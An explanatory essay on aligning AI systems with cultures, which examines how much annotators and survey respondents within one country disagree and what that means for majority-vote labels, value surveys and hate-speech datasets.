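# Disagreement within a culture and the choice of representative annotators

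## What does it mean to align an AI system with a culture?

Cultural alignment means making an AI system's answers fit the knowledge, norms or values of a given population, or measuring how well they fit. For example, a chatbot should correctly say which foods a kosher diet rules out, and a content filter in Australia should detect an insult that only Australians use. The field has grown quickly. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics for "culture" or "cultural" and found over 700 papers from the previous two years. *CultureMINE*, their survey of more than 375 papers, sorts the aims of this work into nine kinds, including getting facts about a culture right, predicting how its members answer value surveys, and acting in line with its values.

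Most projects define a culture by country or language and give it one answer per question. But people who share a country or language often disagree, so someone has to decide whose answers the system will learn. Projects usually make that decision early and with little discussion, when they hire annotators.

### Where human judgment enters

Those people are annotators, who are paid or invited to judge texts, images or AI answers. Developers then use their judgments to train or test a system. Annotators' oldest job is to label examples for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful". They label thousands of posts, and the program learns what "hateful" means only from those labels, so that it can label new posts as the annotators would.

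To train a chatbot, annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. The choice of annotators can affect the model's opinions even when nobody is thinking about culture. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied a model from the AI company Anthropic whose feedback came mainly from North Americans, mostly in English. Its developers had also trained it on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. By default, its opinions were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The feedback may be only part of the reason, since most of the text the model first learned from was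 also in English.

Testing is the third stage that depends on judgment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a cultural benchmark usually pairs each question with one "correct" answer that an annotator wrote or approved. This works tolerably for questions about kosher food, but Oh, Cha and colleagues object in *Culture is Everywhere* that this format reduces culture to trivia. They give gun control as an example where it fails, since framing the issue around individual liberty is characteristically American, yet many Americans put public safety first.

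Finally, a developer can skip the annotators and use an existing opinion survey as the target. The system does well if its answers resemble those that people in a given country gave.

### From five judgments to one label

People from the same country can disagree about how offensive a text is. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed jokes and other short texts, each rated by about twenty US citizens. In one joke, a pun, a Jewish pirate hears that his wife has died and works "shiva", the Jewish period of mourning, into a pirate's oath. Asked how offensive the joke was in general, on a scale up to 5, men gave it 2.1 on average and women 1.0. Texts that mention social identity groups, as this joke does, drew the most disagreement about offensiveness in *D3CODE* (2024), a dataset of such judgments from several world regions.

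Few datasets have twenty raters per item. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used five annotators per country for each of 1,580 online posts and took the majority vote as the country's label. Suppose five Americans judge the pirate joke, and three say it is not offensive while two say it is. The dataset then keeps only the majority label, the answer most annotators gave, which here is "not offensive".

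A classifier trained on this label learns the same thing it would have learned from a five-to-nothing vote, because the label doesn't record the two dissenters or their reasons. One of them may be Jewish and recently bereaved, while the other may have no feelings about the religious part and simply dislike jokes about dead wives. A system meant to avoid hurting either of them would need to know their reasons, because the first objection applies to jokes about Jewish mourning and the second applies to many jokes that have nothing to do with religion.

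The label also depends partly on chance. If 40% of the population found the joke offensive, a randomly drawn panel of five would still label it offensive about 32% of the time. Small groups have much less influence on the label. If the joke were about a religious minority making up a tenth of the country, and offended all of its members and nobody else, about 59% of panels would include no member of the minority, and fewer than 1% would include the three needed to label it offensive.

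Lee and colleagues turned 39,500 individual judgments into 7,900 country labels by majority vote. Others have done the same. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and named six whose builders treated majority votes as the correct answers. One alternative is to keep the label distribution (the share of annotators who gave each answer).

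Still, a single label is sometimes the right goal. A social media company with a content policy needs a classifier that applies it consistently, whatever its annotators think of the policy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labeling for this purpose prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which is meant to find out what people believe. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 for annotators asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.78 for those who applied detailed written guidelines, and 0.15 for those asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech and given only a short definition.

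High agreement among annotators can come from a good rulebook, in which case it is evidence about the rulebook. That is fine for a company enforcing its own policy, but researchers trying to learn what a culture considers offensive have no such rulebook to hand out, because the rule is what they are trying to discover.

### Why the unit is a country or a language

Language is the most common proxy for culture in research on multilingual systems, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). This is largely because language is convenient to use, since every request to a chatbot arrives in some language, while the rest of the user's background usually goes unstated. The same paper shows how little language reveals about the user with the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural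 Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

Researchers use countries to stand for cultures largely because of the way surveys work. The World Values Survey, the usual source of data on values, covered 66 countries and regions in its latest wave, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) notes that the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first. Researchers studying a culture's values therefore get answers already sorted by country and, within limits, by language.

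Lee and colleagues wanted annotators who were citizens and residents of the target country and had spent most of their lives there. They recruited through Prolific for Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the United States, and Tictag for Singapore, depending on where annotators were available. They acknowledge that these platforms have different kinds of users. Labels from Singapore and Britain may therefore differ partly because Tictag and Prolific have different workers.

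Using country as a proxy means letting nationality or residence stand for culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues list some of the cruder results, such as a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Few critics want to abandon the practice entirely. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats proxies as partial evidence about a culture, and AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one of several layers.

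The hate speech data roughly show how much the proxy captures. On average, two countries' majority labels matched on 78.8% of posts. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the annotators into random panels of five, ignoring nationality, two panels matched on about 81%. Nationality therefore carries some information, and a fair amount for Singapore and South Africa, which matched on only 74.0%. But because random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, most of the apparent disagreement between two countries in this dataset would have appeared between any two small groups of annotators from the pool.

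### Comparing a model with a country

Durmus and colleagues set the pattern for using surveys as a target. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and put the questions to their model. For each question they computed two sets of numbers:

- for the country, the number of respondents who chose each option divided by the number who answered;
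- for the model, the probability it assigned to each option.

The similarity between the two distributions is 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of difference that is zero when the distributions are identical. The model's similarity to that country is the mean of this value over all questions.

Durmus and colleagues describe their method as averaging within a country, which can mislead. If a country splits evenly on a question, their data show the split but not who is on each side. A country divided between two hostile religious communities could produce the same percentages as one where opinions follow no pattern. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the forerunner of this work, instead compared models with 60 demographic groups within the United States.

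One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, roughly the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When told to answer as someone from Russia would, the model put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable", the most common answer among Russians. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

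This failure was visible because the measure kept the share of people who gave each answer. Those shares don't determine what the model should have said to a Russian who wanted advice. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". They could leave the question open because they were measuring a model, but anyone building one has to choose how it will respond.

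Later researchers have extended the method but have not solved the problem. Liu and colleagues compared models up to GPT-5 with all 66 countries. Asking questions in a country's own language brought the models' answers closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons, whereas Durmus and colleagues had seen no such benefit from Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Liu and colleagues proposed the average of all human opinion as an ideal target, which leaves the same problem of dissent, now among all people rather than within a country. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) quote the 2023 admission in *Carefully Considering Culture* and start from it.

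### Three questions for an annotator

Part of the difficulty is that annotators can interpret the same question about a custom in different ways. They may think it concerns cultural knowledge, meaning what people in their culture know or do; the perceived norm, meaning what they believe their society considers appropriate, whether or not they agree; or their personal view, meaning what they would do themselves or think right.

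*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses the Indian custom of waiting for the host before starting to eat, and sets it against a guest's wish to begin while the food is hot. A 25-year-old woman in Delhi might always begin at once, though her aunts have scolded her for it since childhood. She can describe the norm well, including when it lapses and what happens to people who break it. She is also the only authority on her own view, which is that the rule is silly. If a developer treats that view as a report on Indian manners, the system will advise visitors to start at once and so offend their hosts. If the developer treats her account of the rule as her view, the dataset will record her as supporting a custom she rejects. Because she has eaten mostly with her own family, she may also know less about how many Indian families actually wait than a foreign waiter who has served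 a thousand family dinners in the city.

Disagreement means something different in each case. If annotators disagree about what people do, some of them are probably mistaken, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to find the answer that is more likely to be right. If they disagree about what the norm is, they may have misjudged what their neighbours approve of, or they may come from places with different norms. If they disagree in their personal views, it may be that none of them is mistaken, and a vote only shows which view is most common among them.

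People answer these questions differently. Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in five countries both what they would do in a situation and what would be socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India allowed personal preference more often for themselves than they thought appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa allowed it less often. The gaps were modest, and participants could not choose a compromise between custom and preference. Meaney and colleagues had American raters judge separately whether a joke was offensive in general and whether it hurt them, either personally or on someone else's behalf. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.60, so raters treated the questions as related but distinct.

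Many datasets leave the question open. Lee and colleagues showed their annotators a definition of hate speech and some examples, then asked them to choose "hate" or "non-hate". Röttger and colleagues gave their third group similar instructions, and its members seem to have relied on their own opinions. The Singapore label for a post is "hate" if at least three of five Singaporean annotators chose it, whether they found the post hateful themselves, thought it met the definition, or expected other Singaporeans to object.

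## How much of the disagreement about values lies inside countries?

Most disagreement about values lies inside countries. In large values surveys, differences between countries usually account for about 10 to 20% of the variation in people's answers, and differences among people in the same country account for the rest. The country share is about 31% for questions about sexuality and about 9% for questions about science and technology.

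Psychologists and management researchers produced most of these figures during a decades-old argument about whether a country can serve as a proxy for a culture. The two sides disagree less about the numbers than the tone of the argument suggests. They mainly disagree about what a culture is, and so about whether it matters that its members hold different values.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

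Suppose people in many countries rate how justifiable divorce is on a ten-point scale. Their ratings vary partly because countries have different averages, and partly because people in each country differ from their own country's average. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the first part as a share of the whole:

ICC = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

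The ICC would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if people within each country all agreed but countries differed.

An ICC of 0.20, which is fairly high for a value survey, means that 20% of the variance in ratings lies between countries and 80% within them. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.45 between countries and 0.89 within them. Suppose a permissive country's average lies one between-country standard deviation above the world mean and a strict country's average lies one below, so that the two averages are 0.89 apart. If one person is drawn at random from each country, the difference between their ratings has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 1.26 (the square root of 0.80 + 0.80). If ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the permissive country gives the higher rating about 76% of the time, so a guess based on nationality would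 be wrong for about a quarter of pairs.

Those two countries are also further apart than most pairs. For two countries picked at random, and one person picked at random from each, the person from the country with the higher average scores higher only about 65% of the time.

The ICC can be low even when compatriots rarely disagree. If 95% of people in every country say that family is very important, the ICC is zero, and two random compatriots disagree less than 10% of the time. If every country splits evenly over some other question, the ICC is again zero, but compatriots disagree half the time. The ICC only describes how disagreement is divided between and within countries, so a separate measure is needed for how much disagreement there is.

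### Country shares in the surveys

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that each measure values differently:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries;
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples from 19 European countries, 42,359 people in all;
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples from 62 countries, 84,887 people in all.

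They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values, such as obedience and politeness, looked like good candidates for values that are shared within a culture but differ between cultures. Either of the first two datasets could understate the role of country, because students may resemble students elsewhere more than their own compatriots, and European countries are fairly similar to each other. The World Values Survey isn't limited to students or to Europe.

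Work values give a similar picture. Much of the research on them descends from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist whose 1980 book scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power as normal. Van Hoorn (2014), in *Differences in work values*, obtained individual answers on Hofstede's values and estimated that about 85% of the variation lies within countries. Hofstede's own figure was more extreme. He reported that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, as Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) note in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*

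Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework or something close to it. Depending on the dimension, 16 to 21% of the variance lay between countries, which is the source of the often-repeated figure that about 80% of cultural variation lies within them. That figure needs careful interpretation because each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, which removed the differences among people within each sample. They also merged some countries into regions, treating the Arab countries as one and most of Africa as another, so real differences between those countries were counted as variation within countries.

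The most detailed breakdown by topic comes from *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025), which computed ICCs for 243 variables in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, using 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty paid judges sorted the suitable questions into domains. The right-hand column below repeats the earlier calculation for each domain, again with one country a standard deviation above the world mean and the other a standard deviation below it.

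| Domain | Share of variance between countries | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |
| Religion | 26% | 80% |
| Corruption | 17% | 74% |
| Migration | 17% | 74% |
| Economic values | 13% | 71% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 67% |

Differences between countries accounted for no more than 50% of the disagreement in any domain. Country matters most in the domain that includes sex between unmarried adults, the question on which Anthropic's model was badly wrong about Russians' views. Russians still disagreed with each other on that question.

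The smaller gaps in the table may not mean much, since economic values come out at 13% with the judges' sorting and under 10% with the survey's own categories. The choice of countries matters more. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Western countries more weight, the new results correlated only 0.60 with the old ones. An ICC depends on the countries sampled as well as the topic, so the 31% figure might not hold for a different set of countries.

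Palikot and colleagues offer several explanations for why views on sexuality and religion vary so much, all of which they thought of after seeing the results. One is that many separate forces shape religion, from geography to population density, and religions in turn try to regulate sex. This seems plausible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why perceptions of corruption also vary so much.

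### Noise, response style and translation

Measurement error certainly produces some of this internal disagreement. A respondent who is tired, or who would have ticked a different box on another day, adds random error to the data. Van Hoorn explains that this error adds the same amount to the within-country variance and to the total, but nothing to the variance between countries. It therefore always inflates the within-country share, making countries look more internally divided than they are.

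Survey answers are noisy, which inflates the within-country share of variation. Van Hoorn's split is 15% between countries and 85% within them. If 40% of the within-country part were pure noise, removing it would raise the between-country share to about 23%. For an even split, 82% of the within-country variation would have to be noise. Answers that noisy would be nearly useless for predicting anything else about the people who gave them.

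Noise probably helps explain why the published figures differ so much. Hofstede's 4.2% is for answers to individual survey questions. Averaging several questions into one score cancels some of the error, which raises the country share without any change in what people think.

Response style is harder to deal with because it can push the ICC in either direction. Some people tick high boxes whatever the question. They lower the ICC if they are scattered across all countries, because they add to the variation within each one, and raise it if they are concentrated in a few, because those countries then seem to value everything more than others do. Researchers usually center the scores, subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings so that only their priorities remain. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends this for a widely used 21-item values scale. However,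 centering makes someone who really does care a great deal about everything indistinguishable from someone who ticks high boxes out of habit.

People may also rate themselves against those around them. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient society might then report being average, which would hide a real difference between countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this and for response style, and ruled out both as alternative explanations of their results.

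The hardest problem in this section to quantify is that questions may mean different things in different places. When asked whether "most people can be trusted", a villager may think of neighbors, while someone in a large city may think of strangers on a train. Researchers can check whether the items in a scale relate to each other in the same way in every country, a property called measurement invariance. If they don't, comparing the countries' averages is risky. But passing the check doesn't prove that respondents had the same thing in mind, and the villager and the city-dweller may well live in the same country. A difference in meaning can therefore create a false gap between countries or a false disagreement inside one.

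### Do smaller places or ethnic groups account for the rest?

Palikot and colleagues repeated their analysis for 7 cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns, villages and other residential areas. The ranking of topics barely changed, with correlations above 0.92 between levels. They caution that differences within these places, including towns, are often much greater than the differences between them.

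Ethnicity seems a more promising candidate. Many people assume that ethnically diverse countries are also culturally diverse, and Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) tested this in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, a working paper covering 76 countries. They first checked, for each country and survey question, whether ethnicity helped predict answers after controlling for age, sex, education and income. It did for 43% of questions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia and only 17% in Latin America.

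Ethnic groups differ in their values. To find out how much of the overall disagreement those differences explain, Desmet and colleagues measured disagreement as the probability that two randomly chosen people give different answers to a randomly chosen question. They call this cultural fractionalization, or CF. For one question, CF is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of people giving each answer. If a population splits 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers, CF is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Across countries, CF averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.43 in Jordan to 0.60 in Zambia.

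CF was almost uncorrelated with ethnic diversity (−0.03). Germany and South Korea are fairly homogeneous ethnically but disagree a lot about values, while Pakistan and Egypt are more ethnically diverse but disagree less. CF was higher in richer and more democratic countries, though some of this difference may reflect caution, since people living under an authoritarian government have reason to give interviewers the expected answer.

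The measure of overlap comes from population genetics, where it describes how distinct two populations are. It is called the fixation index, or FST:

FST = (CF in the whole country − average CF within ethnic groups) ÷ CF in the whole country

FST is 0 if people disagree with members of their own group as often as with everyone else, and 1 if each group is unanimous and the groups differ. It averaged 0.012 across the 76 countries, so two members of the same ethnic group disagree only about 1% less often than two random compatriots. When Desmet and colleagues treated countries as the groups instead, FST was 0.074, about six times as high. Even in India, where ethnicity and values overlap most, FST between ethnic groups was below 0.074.

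FST is known to understate the differences between groups that are internally divided. For example, if a question has four possible answers, one ethnic group might split evenly between the first two and another group of equal size between the last two. Anyone's answer would then identify their group, yet FST would be only 0.33. Desmet and colleagues therefore also computed a chi-squared index, which compares the share of each group giving each answer with the national share. It equals 1.0 in this example. The two indices correlated at 0.98 in the real data, so the flaw makes little practical difference.

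Does 1.2% mean that ethnic differences in values are negligible? I don't think the arithmetic supports that reading.

 

If 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of an equally large group answer yes to a yes-or-no question, FST is 0.012, but a pollster would report the gap of 11 percentage points. A small group can differ much more from everyone else while FST stays low. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a country, and 90% of its members object to a custom that only 40% of everyone else objects to. The gap is 50 points, but FST is just under 0.05 because the minority is so small.

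Small overlaps between ethnicity and values can also have large consequences. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely where the two overlapped more, even though neither ethnic nor cultural diversity had much effect alone. The version published two years later, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), reports that the provision of public goods is also worse there.

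Taras and colleagues also grouped people by occupation, age and gender. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, more than 32 countries and regions did. Occupation also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did, but less of the variance in masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing competition and success over care and quality of life. Age and gender explained almost nothing. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. These figures again describe sample averages, so occupation would explain much less of the difference between individuals.

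### Groups found from the answers themselves

All of these attempts start with a label, such as citizenship or mother tongue, and check whether people who share it also share values. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) instead started with people's answers to nearly 200 questions in each of 81 countries and looked for groups of like-minded people.

First they condensed the answers with principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping questions (such as belief in heaven and belief in hell) with a few scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. Then they used k-means, a clustering algorithm that splits people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. For each country they ran it 1,000 times from random starting points and kept the best result.

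Splitting a country into two such groups reduced the differences within groups by 41.5% on average. The reduction was 13.4% when the country was split by religion, 9.0% by political party, 3.4% by ethnicity and 1.3% by gender.

The algorithm will find two groups in any population, even one with no distinct camps, so its results don't show that the typical country contains two hidden cultures. Splitting a single bell curve down the middle gives two halves whose internal variance is 64% lower than that of the whole. Using only the first principal component, Desmet and colleagues found an average reduction of 68%, which is only slightly more. With two components, a featureless bell-shaped cloud would give a reduction of 32% to 64%, depending on how stretched it is, and the average of 41.5% is well within that range. Thailand, at 69%, is above it and may really have two camps. For most countries,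 the result is better evidence that ethnicity is a poor way to group people by values than that some other pair of distinct groups exists.

The two groups in a country are hard to tell apart by their demographics. On average, they differed by less than half a point on a ten-point income scale and by about half a year of schooling. Religion was the main exception. The share of people with no religious denomination differed by 21 percentage points on average, by 75 points in South Korea, and by almost nothing in Nigeria.

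A label's usefulness can also change over time. In the United States, differences between the voters of different parties made up less than 5% of all differences in values before 2000, and around 15% in the last decade of the data. The underlying groups had hardly changed in forty years. *Latent Polarization* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2025), which uses a later version of the method, also concludes that American parties have come to match a division in values that already existed.

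In *Political cultures*, Blaydes and Grimmer (2019) used a statistical model that treats each country as a different mixture of subcultures found all over the world. They found that agreement on values varies substantially from country to country, so a single global figure such as 85% will be too high for some countries and too low for others.

### The case for nations as units

*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known recent defense of treating nations as cultural units. It accepts that individuals vary but argues that culture is by definition collective, so a measure dominated by differences between individuals is the wrong test. It compares a national culture to a gravitational field, with people scattered around a center and also pulled by subcultures that orbit the same center. In World Values Survey data, the paper found that differences between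 nations explained most of the variation in values once individuals' answers were averaged by town or region. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained a negligible amount more.

Minkov and Hofstede also found that regions in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the English-speaking countries tend to cluster with other regions of the same nation. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) extended the analysis to Europe.

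How can nations explain most of the variation among towns and so little of the variation among people? Averaging does it. The average of *k* randomly chosen people from a country still contains the whole of the between-country variance, but only 1/*k* of the within-country variance, because individual differences cancel out. The share of the variation in such averages that reflects real differences between countries is called their reliability:

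reliability = *k* · ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · ICC)

With one person, the reliability is simply the ICC. At an ICC of 0.10, a thousand respondents give 100 ÷ 100.9, or 0.99. Survey a different thousand people in each country and the national averages would come out almost the same, although nine-tenths of the variation is still among compatriots. Even at an ICC of 0.01, a thousand respondents give 0.91. (Five give only 0.36 at an ICC of 0.10, which is a problem for small annotator panels.)

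The same arithmetic applies to towns. Suppose that countries account for 10% of the variance in some value, differences between towns in the same country for 2%, and differences between individuals in the same town for 88%. Palikot and colleagues had about 25 respondents per residential area. Averaging 25 people shrinks the individual part from 88 to about 3.5, so the country share of the remaining variance rises from 10% to 64%, even though no individual's views have changed.

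So both sets of findings can be true, and the dispute is largely about which of them a researcher needs. Taras and colleagues require that people have similar values within a country and different values across countries, while Akaliyski and colleagues require only that nations have distinct and stable centers. Minkov and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative culturology and cross-cultural psychology*, describe two separate research traditions, one studying societies and the other studying how culture shapes individual minds, and blame a lack of progress on the failure to tell them apart.

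By this formula, if the samples that Taras and colleagues pooled had been random draws of 100 people from each country, an ICC of 0.10 would put over 90% of the variance in sample averages between countries. They found only about 20%, probably because the samples were far from random. They came from different decades and different walks of life, and their members were 29 years old on average, with 14 years of education. Averaging cancels out random differences between people, which Akaliyski and colleagues call the "miracle of aggregation", but it can't correct for having asked only students.

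Averaging over questions works much like averaging over people. To check their clustering method, Desmet and colleagues pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and used an algorithm to sort them into three groups without data on nationality. One group contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the other Americans fell into the same group as most Zimbabweans. The test was easy because the three countries are on different continents, but the method also picked up a border inside one country. When it divided German respondents from 1997 into two groups, 77% of people in the former East fell into the same group.

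This is compatible with low ICCs. In the earlier example of a permissive and a strict country, with an ICC of 0.20, someone who saw one answer could correctly guess which of the two countries it came from about 69% of the time. With ten such answers, the guess would be right about 94% of the time if the answers were unrelated within each country. Real answers are related, so reaching that accuracy would take more than ten, but the surveys have around 200.

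A developer who adapts a chatbot to a country has to infer in the other direction, from where a user lives to what that user thinks about one question. The relevant number for this is the ICC. Inferring a particular person's view from a national average is the ecological fallacy, and a larger survey doesn't make it any safer. A survey of a thousand people can establish almost exactly where the average Indian stands on divorce, but a woman in Delhi who asks for advice about her own divorce may hold a very different view.

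Schwartz, whose paper with Fischer had found little sign that people within a nation share values, gave the defenders a reply in 2014 that is harder to dismiss. He argued that a society's culture is a system of values external to individuals. It underlies the society's institutions, and people experience it as pressure and expectation whether or not they share its values. On this view, researchers had been wrong to look for culture in the values that individuals share, and a country could have a strong culture that many of its people privately reject.

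If Schwartz is right, most value surveys measure culture only indirectly, because they ask people for their own views, and the high within-country shares describe those views. People who disagree about whether divorce is justifiable may still agree about what their neighbors would say, so the ICC for a question about the perceived norm could be a good deal higher.

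## How much do annotators from the same country disagree?

Two annotators from the same country give a post the same hate speech label roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they each tossed a coin. Taking a majority vote within a panel reduces the effect of this disagreement, but two panels from the same country would still choose different labels fairly often. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they attribute a difference between two countries' labels to culture.

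### Country panels and mixed panels

One way to test whether nationality makes a difference is to compare panels from a single country with panels of the same size drawn at random from all the countries. If it makes no difference, both kinds of panel should match equally often.

Lee and colleagues compared single-country panels with mixed panels in CREHate, their dataset of hate speech judgments from five countries. For every post, they drew two random mixed panels of five from all 25 annotators, and they repeated this 100,000 times. Panels from different countries matched each other only about two percentage points less often than the mixed panels did (78.8% against 81%). The gap is probably not due to chance, since the mixed-panel figure typically varied by less than one point between repetitions.

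Agreement varies widely around the average. Australia and Britain matched on 83.7% of posts, clearly more often than the mixed panels did. This makes sense because disagreement between mixed panels reflects national differences as well as individual ones. Suppose 80% of Americans and 20% of Singaporeans would call a certain post hateful. Two panels of five Americans would return the same label about 89% of the time, and an American and a Singaporean panel about 11% of the time. Two panels that draw equally on both countries would match only half the time, and the mixed-panel check would count that mismatch as ordinary disagreement between individuals.

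Two separate panels from the same country would make a cleaner baseline. CREHate has only one panel per country, but its agreement figures allow a rough estimate. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.34 among Singaporeans to 0.46 among Americans. If about half the posts are hateful and they range smoothly from clear-cut to evenly contested (a beta distribution), an alpha of 0.40 implies that two annotators from the same country agree on 70% of posts, and that two panels of five such annotators agree on about 81%. The mixed-panel figure is the same, so the choice of baseline hardly matters for CREHate.

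It matters more for memes. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) applied the same check to 300 memes, with at least five annotators from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China.

| How often two panels gave the same label | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Panels from different countries, on average | 78.8% | 74% |
| Mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Panels from the same country (estimated as above) | 81% | 83% |
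| Closest pair of countries | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (United States and Germany) |
| Furthest pair of countries | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (United States and India) |

Panels from different countries disagreed on 26% of the memes, compared with 21% for panels of mixed nationality and perhaps 17% for two panels from the same country. Measured against the same-country figure, nationality accounts for about a third of the disagreement between countries, compared with about a tenth in CREHate. Part of that third may be due to language, because each country's annotators saw the captions in their own language, while CREHate's annotators all read the same English text.

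Agreement between countries also varied widely by topic. Countries matched on 78% of memes about religion but on 61% of those about LGBTQ+ people. In the LGBTQ+ category, the United States and China matched on 42%, below the 50% expected from coin flips. That figure comes from few memes, because all the memes in that category were about transgender people, one of the dataset's 15 topics, but it would still be hard to explain as ordinary disagreement among individuals.

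### Later studies

These two studies are from 2023 and 2024, and several later datasets have panels too small to repeat the check well. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used two annotators per country, whose ratings of how specific each item was to their country's sensitivities had an average weighted kappa of 0.50. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) split its 12 Indian annotators into Tamil, Hindi and English groups of four.

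In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) asked three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to label 1,095 chatbot dialogues as safe or unsafe. Four of the six were living abroad, none for more than five years. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.19 among the Nigerians, 0.42 among the Indians and 0.32 among all six. If nationality had been the main source of disagreement, combining the two groups should have pushed agreement below both national figures.

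The volunteers' combined labels matched the dataset's original Western labels on only 55% of dialogues. Some of this gap comes from how the two sets of labels were made rather than from culture. Automatic classifiers produced the original labels in two of the five categories, including unqualified professional advice, which had the most mismatches. When the volunteers split three to three, the combined label was "unsafe".

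Indians also agreed with each other more than Nigerians did (about 0.80 versus 0.55) in *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender. This doesn't necessarily mean that Nigerians are more divided, because each country's annotators labelled their own set of 3,200 comments, and one unusual person can lower the agreement of a small panel. For hate speech, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found less variation, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.64 across its samples from English-speaking countries. Its annotators chose between "hate", "offensive" and "neutral", so those figures aren't directly comparable with CREHate's.

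In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) extend the mixed-panel idea to test any way of dividing annotators, such as by gender or race. They measure polarization, which is how strongly ratings cluster around two or more separate answers. For a comment rated by 80 men and 20 women, their test checks whether ratings are less polarized within those two groups than within groups of 80 and 20 drawn repeatedly at random from the same 100 ratings. They also show why the test must be run on one comment at a time. If men find one comment toxic and women another, pooling the two comments makes both groups look equally divided and hides the difference between them.

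Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments whose polarization no grouping could explain, but only in datasets with five or six annotators per comment. In datasets with 70 or more, there was always some group without internal polarization. This is close to inevitable, since among 70 people choosing from a handful of options, at least three will choose the same one. The unexplained polarization may therefore be due more to the small number of annotators than to the comments.

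A small average effect of nationality can still do harm if it is concentrated in particular items. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) grouped annotators by their position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. It estimated that datasets without annotators from some of the map's regions could miss about 10% of unsafe items. This is compatible with the CREHate result, because an average over all posts includes many posts that nearly everyone labels the same way.

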